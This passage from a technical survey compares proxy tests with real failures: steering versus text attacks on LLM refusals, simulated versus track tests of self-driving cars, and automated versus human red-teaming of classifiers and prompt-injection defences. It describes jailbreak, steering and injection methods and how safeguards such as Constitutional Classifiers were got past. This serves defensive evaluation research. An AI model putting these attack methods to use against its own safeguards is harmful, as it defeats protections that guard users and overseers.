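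1. Take a steered prompt and any candidate prompt, and let $g(\Theta)$ be the squared distance between the steered state of the first and the natural state of the second. The two match only if $g(\Theta)=0$.
2. In a transformer with smooth activation functions, $g$ is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. This includes the steering vector, which is itself a combination of hidden states.
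3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, as a curve has no area. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights with $g>0$. Mishra and colleagues construct one, for example by setting most weights to zero so that the hidden state records only a token or its position.
4. Random initial weights have zero probability of landing in a set of volume zero, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a finite number of ordinary training steps doesn't move them there.
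5. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and finitely many sets of volume zero together still have volume zero. So almost surely no candidate matches.

Someone could deliberately choose a vector that makes the states match at one position. But Mishra and colleagues proved that if the same vector is added at the next position, the states almost surely differ again.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that common transformer layers can produce any output vectors from suitable input vectors, which matters when an attacker can choose embeddings freely. Such a layer computes $x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN rescales $x$ to a bounded length, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ has norm at most some $M$. For any target $y$, the map $x\mapsto y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ sends a ball of radius $M+\lVert y\rVert+1$ into itself. Some point $x^*$ in the ball therefore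 maps to itself by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so $x^*+f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))=y$.

Jiang and Haghtalab used an unrestricted embedding attack to get the small model GPT-2 to produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after its training. Such an attack can therefore succeed against any such model, however safe, so we learn nothing about a model from the mere fact that one exists. An attacker who can only write text is limited to the model's vocabulary.

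### Trying to find the missing prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

Their main tool was SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. Nikolaou and colleagues had used it to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without an error. In the new experiment, SipIt recovered the prompts from natural hidden states, but it failed at the first token on steered states, for every model and prompt. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back. The model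 answered it as it would without steering, so converting the steered states to text removed the attack, as it had with optimized embeddings.

SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. To relax this assumption, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. They compared the resulting hidden states on the request and answer with those produced by steering. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But its hidden states moved further from the steered ones as examples were added. In the other two models, adding examples did not reduce the distance either.

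The prompt attack and steering therefore seem to overcome refusal in different ways, though total distance is a crude measure of this. A long series of examples changes the hidden states in many ways unrelated to refusal. Measuring only the change along the steering vector would better show whether the two attacks have anything in common.

In another test, Mishra and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a steered answer and told it to copy the text. The model reproduced the answer word for word, but its hidden states did not match the steered ones. An attacker learns nothing new from a copied answer, but the test shows that a prompt can produce the same output as steering without exactly matching the steered hidden states.

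### The model that resisted text but not steering

Mishra and colleagues then compared steering with a simple text attack on 572 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model did not refuse. The last model is the version of Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to withstand perturbed hidden states.

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
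| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 91.0 |

Steering and the text attack both succeeded against six of the models. Against the seventh, steering succeeded on 91% of requests and the text attack on none, so for this model, success with steering did not predict success with this text attack. The model's training, meant to resist this kind of internal attack, had transferred to text even though the model remained vulnerable to steering.

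Other prompt attacks would probably work on the model at least some of the time, since they sometimes succeeded against a latent-trained Llama-3-8B from the same developers in the MixAT experiments. The success rates reported for steering may also be too high, because Mishra and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

### What the theorem leaves open

There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so they can produce only finitely many points in the continuous space of hidden states. Almost any change to a hidden state therefore produces a state that no prompt can match, even a change of one billionth that has no effect on the answer. The theorem applies to both harmless and harmful perturbations, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide which ones to worry about.

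Nikolaou and colleagues proved, for example, that SipIt still recovers the original prompt if each hidden state moves by less than half the smallest distance between the states for two different tokens at that position. A state moved this way matches no prompt exactly, but it is close to one that a real prompt produces.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65536}$ values, or about $10^{19{,}700}$. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{41{,}800}$ prompts of 8,192 tokens, so some of these prompts must share a final hidden state. But such collisions are hard to find in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) found none among sampled prompts at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits. Rounding alone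 is therefore unlikely to make a strongly steered state match one produced by a prompt.

An attacker only needs a prompt that produces a state close enough to the steered one. Suppose a steered state has a score of −2, where negative scores mean failure, and the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. Then every state less than 4 units away also fails, and any prompt that produces one of these states is a realizable attack. The theorem shows that the distance to the nearest state a prompt can produce is above zero, but not whether it is less than 4. Mishra and colleagues leave this question for future work.

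Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured closeness from the other direction. They began with a prompt that changes a model's behaviour, such as an instruction to flatter the user, and recorded the change $\Delta_P$ that it makes to the hidden states. They compared this with the change $\Delta_S$ from steering, using the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta_P-\Delta_S\rVert_2}{\lVert\Delta_P\rVert_2}.$$

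An error of 1 means steering comes no closer to the prompted states than doing nothing. Adding a constant vector at one layer gave an error above 1 at that layer and below 1 only in later layers. The prompt affected some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, which a constant vector cannot reproduce.

More flexible steering, whose strength varies by token and layer, did much better. In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 on, it matched the prompt's effect more closely than other instructions with the same purpose did. If equivalent prompts differ this much, an exact match is too strict a test of whether a prompt could do the same thing as steering. However, Heyman and Vandeputte fitted the steering to a prompt they already had, so an evaluator who starts with a successful steering attack still has to find out whether a prompt with a similar effect exists.

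Spurious attacks might be less likely if steering stayed close to the model's natural hidden states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this kind of steering on questions like which day comes four days after Monday, by fitting a surface to the natural hidden states and steering along it. The outputs stayed close to those the model produces on its own, while steering in a straight line moved them far away. Applying the method to refusals would show whether attacks restricted to such a surface forecast prompt attacks better.

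### How a forecast can work without matching prompts

Che and colleagues compare success rates across models, while Mishra and colleagues ask whether one particular state has an exact counterpart. A simplified example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request when its hidden state exceeds a threshold along some direction. An attacker's prompts produce values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 along that direction equally often, while steering produces values spread uniformly between 0 and 4.

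| Threshold | Prompts that succeed | Steering attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 12.5% |

Steering has zero probability of producing a whole number, so almost surely no steered state matches a prompt. The success rates of steering and prompting are still perfectly correlated, because both depend on the model's threshold. On the model with the highest threshold, steering sometimes succeeds but no prompt does.

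In real models, a single threshold may not determine whether both attacks succeed. If developers train a model to ignore the direction that an evaluator uses for steering, the steering attack may fail while prompts that work differently still succeed. A forecast fitted to older models would then underestimate how often prompt attacks succeed. For the latent-trained Llama-3-8B, a forecast would have greatly overestimated the text attack's success if it had assumed the same 91% rate as the attack on internals.

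Across the seven models in that comparison, success with steering and success with text correlate at 0.94, but without the latent-trained model the correlation is −0.25. Steering succeeded on at least 98% of requests for each of the other six, so their steering scores differ too little to predict differences in their text scores. Recording the weakest steering that makes each model comply would separate the models better than using a fixed strength that defeats nearly all of them.

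The unlearning experiments support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on biology papers was strong enough to serve as a cautious estimate, but it brought most models back to nearly the same accuracy. Pruning and training on Wikipedia text best predicted the results of the institute's new attack, though neither was designed to recover the missing knowledge.

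## Driving systems: failures in simulation against failures on a test track

Road tests alone cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe. Showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres and would expose other people to the failures the tests are meant to find (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*). Developers therefore test driving software largely in simulators, where they can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like.

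A simulator only approximates real driving. It may leave out some situations and get the scores of others wrong, so unlike a neural network verifier, it can miss failures as well as raise false alarms. Let $s_{\text{sim}}(x)$ and $s_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the scores of situation $x$ in simulation and in reality.

If $|s_{\text{sim}}(x)-s_{\text{real}}(x)|\le e$ for every situation $x$, a simulated score above $e$ would prove that the system is safe in that situation, and a score below $-e$ would prove that it fails. Only situations with scores in between would need a real test. Without such a bound on the error, researchers have to measure how often simulated and real tests agree on whether the system fails.

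### Formal scenario testing

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared failures in simulation with failures of a full-size car on a test track. They described the test scenario in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. A Scenic program fixes some details of a scene and gives probability distributions for others, so each sample from the program is a concrete test case.

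They stated the safety requirement in metric temporal logic, which expresses conditions on how a situation develops over time:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{dist}>2.5\text{ m}).$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and $\mathit{dist}$ is the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of a pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre. A tool called VerifAI draws test cases, runs them in the simulator and scores how nearly each one violates the requirement:

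$$\rho=\min_t \mathit{dist}(t)-2.5\text{ m}.$$

A negative $\rho$ indicates a failure, and a small positive $\rho$ indicates a near failure. VerifAI can use the results of earlier tests to guide its search towards failures.

### The hesitating pedestrian

In the test scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated, and then walked on. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds, with each value varying uniformly within its range. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu.

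The simulation used a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. Fremont and colleagues built the copy from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs, and it reproduced even the bumps and cracks in the road. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated the requirement.

The researchers chose two failures (F), three marginal cases that passed but had parameters close to those of failures (M), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S) for the track. They left out another group of simulated failures, with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. On the track, a motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

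| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
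| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, 14 were safe (93.3%). The exception was a near miss in case M3, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. M3's simulated score did not indicate this risk, since its margin was larger than S1's. The only hint was that cases with similar parameters had failed in simulation. This is one example, but it suggests checking the results of similar scenarios as well as a scenario's own score.

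### How much 23 runs can show

Five of the eight simulated failures recurred on the track, but the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 91% (exact 95% confidence interval). For the 14 of 15 simulated passes that also passed on the track, the interval is 68% to 99.8%. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that control smart homes, uses the term *false clearance risk* for the chance that something fails in reality after passing in simulation. Here that risk is estimated at one in 15, with an interval from 0.2% to 32%.

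The simulator seemed to separate dangerous cases from safe ones. If the six unsafe runs had fallen at random among the 23, the chance of at least five being in the F cases would be below 1%. But this calculation and the intervals treat the runs as independent, although runs of the same case share the same parameters. Zhan and colleagues likewise warn that repeated trials on one deployment are not independent deployments. The evidence is much weaker if we count cases instead of runs. Three of the seven cases had an unsafe run, including both F cases, and two cases picked at random would both be among those three with probability 1/7.

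The percentages also depend on the 2.5-metre limit. One F2 run broke it by only 6 centimetres, so with a limit of 2.4 metres, four of the eight predicted failures would have recurred. With a limit of 3 metres, one run of S1, supposedly a clearly safe case, would have counted as a missed failure.

When nearly every case passes in simulation, even a low false clearance risk can mean many missed failures. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 cases, running each once would produce about 16 failures among the roughly 26 cases the simulator flagged and about 85 among those it cleared. This estimate is probably too pessimistic because the track tests deliberately included marginal cases. But the two clearly safe cases were run only five times in total, and five safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 52%.

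### Why the track differed from its digital copy

Some of the disagreement came from how the tests were staged. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so the team started it by hand after a countdown. To allow for staging errors, Fremont and colleagues extracted the actual parameters from four track runs with accurate position records, then simulated each run five times with those parameters.

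The Skorokhod distance measures the worst deviation between two of the car's trajectories, in space or time. The average distance between the real run and its simulations ranged from about 5 to 11, in metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between simulations of the same run. A bound on this distance would let temporal-logic guarantees transfer from the simulator to the track. But the cases predicted safe had simulated margins of only 1.55 to 3.45 metres, so deviations of 5 or more rule out a useful guarantee.

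The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope. Differences in laser data and computer hardware may also have contributed. Repeated simulations gave different results even though the simulator was deterministic, so some of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

The unsafe runs still seem to have exposed real faults in the driving software. Fremont and colleagues replayed them and attributed four of the six to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

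### Replacing the simulator part by part

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the part of a simulation that causes wrong verdicts. They used a small vehicle on indoor tracks and compared four kinds of test:

- *Software-in-the-loop*: the driving software runs in a fully simulated world.
- *Vehicle-in-the-loop*: a real vehicle moves, but the software receives simulated sensor data.
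- *Mixed reality*: the vehicle and its sensor data are real, with simulated objects inserted into the data.
- *Real world*: the vehicle, sensor data and obstacles are all real.

The tests used two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network trained on real images to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system located obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path and followed it. The easy course had obstacles on straight sections, the hard course had them on or just after a bend, and a third course was in an unfamiliar room. The table shows how many runs ended with the vehicle colliding or leaving its lane.

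| System and course | Real world | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
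| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The real vehicle and the full simulation failed at similar rates, in 7 and 5 of 29 runs respectively, but never in corresponding runs. The full simulation therefore missed every real failure, and all the failures it produced were false alarms.

Differences in sensing explain most of this. On the hard course, the end-to-end system still failed every time when a real vehicle replaced the simulated one, but it stopped failing once it received real camera images. For the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded. The earlier real failures had come from errors in detecting obstacles, which did not show up in simulation because the simulator's sensor data was idealized.

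The surroundings in the new room also caused difficulty for the end-to-end system, because they looked different from its training images. The simulated room didn't reproduce this difficulty. The modular system, which relied on depth, had no trouble in the new room.

The simulated vehicle also turned more tightly to the left, with a turning radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real vehicle's 1.79 metres. This seems to have affected the verdicts less than obstacle detection did. When the modular system was given the true obstacle positions, its simulated and real paths on the hard course differed by only 0.25 metres, compared with 1.37 metres when it had to detect the obstacles. Putting a real vehicle in the loop brought back two of the modular system's failures, but at a different obstacle, so matching failure counts would not have shown that the test reproduced the real problem.

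Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row. It is also the closest substitute for a real test, because it uses the real vehicle and track and simulates only selected objects, much as researchers draw patches onto photographs before printing them. The experiment used a toy-sized vehicle, three courses and graphics that were not fully photorealistic, so it can't show how large each source of error would be for a full-size car.

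### The wider record

Few studies compare safety outcomes such as collisions, the comparison that matters most here. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 132 compared simulation with reality directly. Only 34 reported safety outcomes, while 107 compared sensor data or perception. A more realistic image may not change the car's behaviour, but a small timing error can change the test result when the car barely stops in time. The review therefore recommends running each scenario both in simulation and physically, counting all four combinations of pass and fail, and separating routine scenarios from those close to the limit.

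Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported similar problems, describing lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. The study concludes that simulation evidence does not always transfer reliably to deployed vehicles.

A second simulator can make testing more efficient without showing whether the failures are real. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to predict when a fast simulator and a detailed one would give the same verdict, and used the detailed one only when the classifier predicted they would differ. This found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone. However, the study also used the detailed simulator to confirm failures, so some might not occur on a real road. In Zhan and colleagues' smart-home experiments, two simulators always agreed on the cases both covered,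 and only physical measurements revealed the failures both had missed.

### From simulated failures to a failure rate on the road

Finding failures and estimating how often they will happen are different tasks. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure rate as

$$\theta=\int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

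where $I(x)$ is 1 if the car fails in scenario $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{Op}$ is the distribution of scenarios that the car will meet in use. The 2% of simulated failures with the hesitating pedestrian is not such a rate, because the researchers chose the parameter ranges. Estimating $\theta$ would also require knowing how often pedestrians behave this way, and the failure rates and frequencies of all other kinds of scenario.

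Let $\theta^r$ and $\theta^s$ be the true failure rates on the road and in the simulator, and let hats mark estimates from tests. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the estimates into

$$\hat\theta^s-\hat\theta^r=(\hat\theta^s-\theta^s)+(\theta^s-\theta^r)+(\theta^r-\hat\theta^r).$$

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. The middle term, the simulator's bias, remains until someone improves the simulator, and the last term shrinks only with more real tests.

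In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but a normal approximation gives only 83%. After the developers improve the simulator, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios, which just meets the requirement. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios then give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

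That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and the allowed difference of 2 percentage points is more than half the measured rate. The rates can also be similar when the failures are different, as happened with the small vehicle. The test treats errors in both directions the same, although Zhao and colleagues consider false alarms tolerable and missed hazards potentially catastrophic.

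The method works least well for rare, serious failures. A car that has no crashes in 500 road scenarios could still crash in up to 0.6% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence. A simulator that also produces no crashes would agree perfectly with this sample, even if it could not reproduce the situations that cause crashes. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that statistical agreement must be combined with evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development.

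## Simulated red teamers against human attackers

A simulation can replace the attacker, as it replaced the road in the driving tests. *Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does, and developers of chat models often give this job to another language model. The attacker model writes ordinary text that anyone could send, so its successful attacks are realizable. But it only approximates how a person would search, including which strategies they would try, how long they would persist and how they would react to a refusal.

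The set $R$ of prompts that the attacker model would try lies inside the real input set $S$, so $m_R\ge m_S$. In the usual case of containment, $S$ lies inside $R$ and the inequality is reversed. A successful attack in $R$ proves that the system is vulnerable, provided that the judge scored the answer correctly. The main risk is missing attacks that a person may try but the attacker model never would, so a failed search proves little.

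### Language models that write test cases

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic method, in which one language model writes test prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The paper tries four ways of producing the prompts. The attacking model can work from an instruction alone, imitate a few examples, train on a larger set of examples, or learn by reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. *No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated these four methods with smaller models.

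Reinforcement learning tends to make the attacker repeat a few patterns that have already worked, as *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Many successful attacks may then exploit the same weakness, while other weaknesses go unnoticed.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an attacker model found prompts whose answers a classifier rated as more than 50% likely to be toxic, while none of the human participants did. At least one of the model's successes came from a fault in the classifier. The attacker asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, the target politely replied that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier gave this reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic. People trying to provoke offensive answers had little reason to look for such a fault.

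### Contractors against an injury classifier

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to fine-tune a language model to act as an attacker, but this failed, so they relied mainly on human attackers. Their system had to continue a story by one sentence without injuring anyone. One model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those it scored as too likely to contain an injury. The system failed when the classifier accepted a sentence that contained an injury.

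The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then added three kinds of adversarial example. Contractors wrote the first kind by hand, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these to make the second. For the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words whose embeddings had the largest gradients and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The tool used the relaxed space to guide the search, and the contractors made sure that the text still described an injury.

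The table shows the average number of minutes that contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors took to find a failure with each attack, but they still found failures in under an hour. The training had included examples of both attacks. On ordinary excerpts, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training, too few misses to reveal a difference.

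Four months later, Redwood Research, which ran the project, concluded that its original announcement had been too positive. One researcher had since used the tool to get a sentence beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" past the classifier, which put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. Finding this example took about 40 minutes. The contractors had mostly found borderline injuries because they had been told to aim for the lowest possible score, and many of them reused simple tactics.

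Redwood Research suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier recognizing signs that an example had been made this way. If so, an attacker with different tactics could still exploit the same weaknesses. The doubled search time therefore applies to contractors following those instructions and may not apply to other human attackers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the chat model Claude, has tested a defence against both automated and human attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check a user's input and another to check Claude's answer as it appears, stopping it if necessary. Language models generated most of the harmful training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The researchers varied these examples by translating and paraphrasing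 them and by applying known jailbreaks. They also had an attacker model write new attacks from descriptions of jailbreak techniques.

The aim was to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, where a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps.

| Test | Attackers | Effort | Result |
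| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | 183 active participants | over 3,000 hours | no universal jailbreak |
| Improved version | automated | about 10,000 prompts | success rate of 4.4%, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| Public trial | 339 participants | about 3,700 hours | one universal jailbreak |

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance to attacks is little evidence of how well a usable product would resist them. The improved version's refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of Claude without classifiers. In the automated test, which included techniques left out of training, no single text transformation got answers to all ten questions.

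Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, describes the public trial that followed. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak that the automated test had missed. The low average success rate was accurate, but it didn't show that every strategy would fail, and an attacker needs only one that works.

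The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker without expertise would have to find out by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the trial, although in practice it could respond to attacks as they appeared.

People also found faults that an attack on the classifiers alone would not reveal. One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype relied on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Most of the best remaining attempts exploited the grading, either by asking vaguer, more innocent questions or by obtaining answers that earned points for their length. Even a model without safety training successfully answered only about 16% of a random sample of the participants' prompts, probably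 because people had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed weaknesses in this design. For example, a disguised answer could look harmless to a classifier that did not see the request. They therefore used a classifier that reads the request and answer together. To save computing power, they added a smaller classifier to the next version to screen conversations first. In the final version, a simple detector that reads Claude's hidden states does this first screening.

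The table shows the results of paid human testing. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column gives the number of attacks that did this for all eight.

| Design | Prompts submitted | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 prompts | All eight questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
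| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

About 1,700 hours of testing found only one high-risk vulnerability in the final version, which refused 0.05% of production traffic. But the vulnerability counts are small, and if the first and final designs were equally vulnerable per prompt, the final one would still have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time.

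Human testing can miss attacks too. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The best test may therefore combine human attackers with automated tools.

These results also don't show how much the attacker model contributed to training, because Sharma and colleagues did not repeat the human tests with a classifier trained without that model. They did find that using more training data and more kinds of text transformation generally improved detection of held-out automated attacks.

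### Training against an attacker model

A prompt injection study that had little success with perturbed embeddings, *SecPO*, did measure the effect of an attacker model. Its starting point was Meta-SecAlign, the defence trained on fixed injections. Chen and colleagues replaced these with injections that PAIR's attacker model had improved. For each training example, the process works as follows:

1. The attacker model proposes eight versions of the injection.
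2. The model in training responds to all of them.
3. A judge scores how far each response followed the injection and suggests improvements.
4. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round.

After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the best injection found. Chen and colleagues ran this process on Llama-3.1-8B and saved the injections. They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on these injections without searching for new ones.

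The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool that the attacker wants. The test attack was a genetic search with up to 800 attempts per case, and it was not used in training. It succeeded against the undefended Qwen model in 81.3% of cases, against Meta-SecAlign in 78.8% and against the new defence in 8.8%. The benchmark's fixed injections succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in only 2.2% of cases, so testing with them alone would have missed nearly all of its vulnerability.

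The adaptive test had 80 cases, so 8.8% means seven successful attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 17%. The new defence did not reduce the agent's performance on ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Although it was trained only on text, it also blocked every attack that wrote instructions into images. Those attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal.

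The improvement has two sources, because Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Let $y_w$ be the answer to the user's request and $y_l$ the answer that follows the injection. For either answer $y$, define

$$r(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')-\log\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the undefended original and $x'$ is the input with the injection. Both losses equal $\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(r(y_w)-r(y_l))}\big)$ for a positive constant $\beta$, so training raises $r(y_w)$ relative to $r(y_l)$. The losses differ only in $x$, the input that the original model receives. DPO, the loss in Meta-SecAlign, sets $x$ to the input with the injection. It therefore compares the model with an original that the attack has already misled. The new loss, SecPO, sets $x$ to the input without the injection. For any one example, the two gradients have the same direction, but SecPO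 gives more weight to injections that strongly influence the original model.

Chen and colleagues measured the two changes separately on another benchmark, SEP, which hides instructions in material for ordinary language tasks. The table shows attack success rates in percent. TAP again searches through rewritten prompts, while PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker model for each target. The last column shows how much of the total reduction in attack success came from adding the attacker model, before changing the loss.

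| Model and test attack | Fixed injections, DPO | Attacker model, DPO | Attacker model, SecPO | Attacker model's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, genetic | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 | 78% |
| Llama, TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 73% |
| Llama, PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 81% |
| Qwen, genetic | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 | 41% |
| Qwen, TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 | 56% |
| Qwen, PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 95% |

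The attacker model accounts for most of the reduction on Llama. On Qwen, its share varies from 41% to 95%. Against two of the three attacks, it helped Qwen less than Llama, perhaps because the injections had been optimized against Llama. These shares also depend on the order in which the changes are added. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on fixed injections with the new loss, so it doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone.

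There is no breakdown for AgentDojo of how much the new loss and the attacker model each contributed. In the closest comparison, Qwen under the genetic search on SEP, the new loss contributed more than the attacker model. It would therefore be wrong to credit the whole drop from 78.8% to 8.8% to training on simulated attacks.

All the attackers in these tests were programs, so the results show that hardening transfers from one automated search to others, but people might still do better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who developed the genetic search, tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. On a selected subset of tests, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human attackers collectively in 100%. The human figure pools attempts by more than 500 competition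 participants, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search. It does suggest that a determined group could exceed the 8.8% measured for SecPO.

### Errors of automated judges

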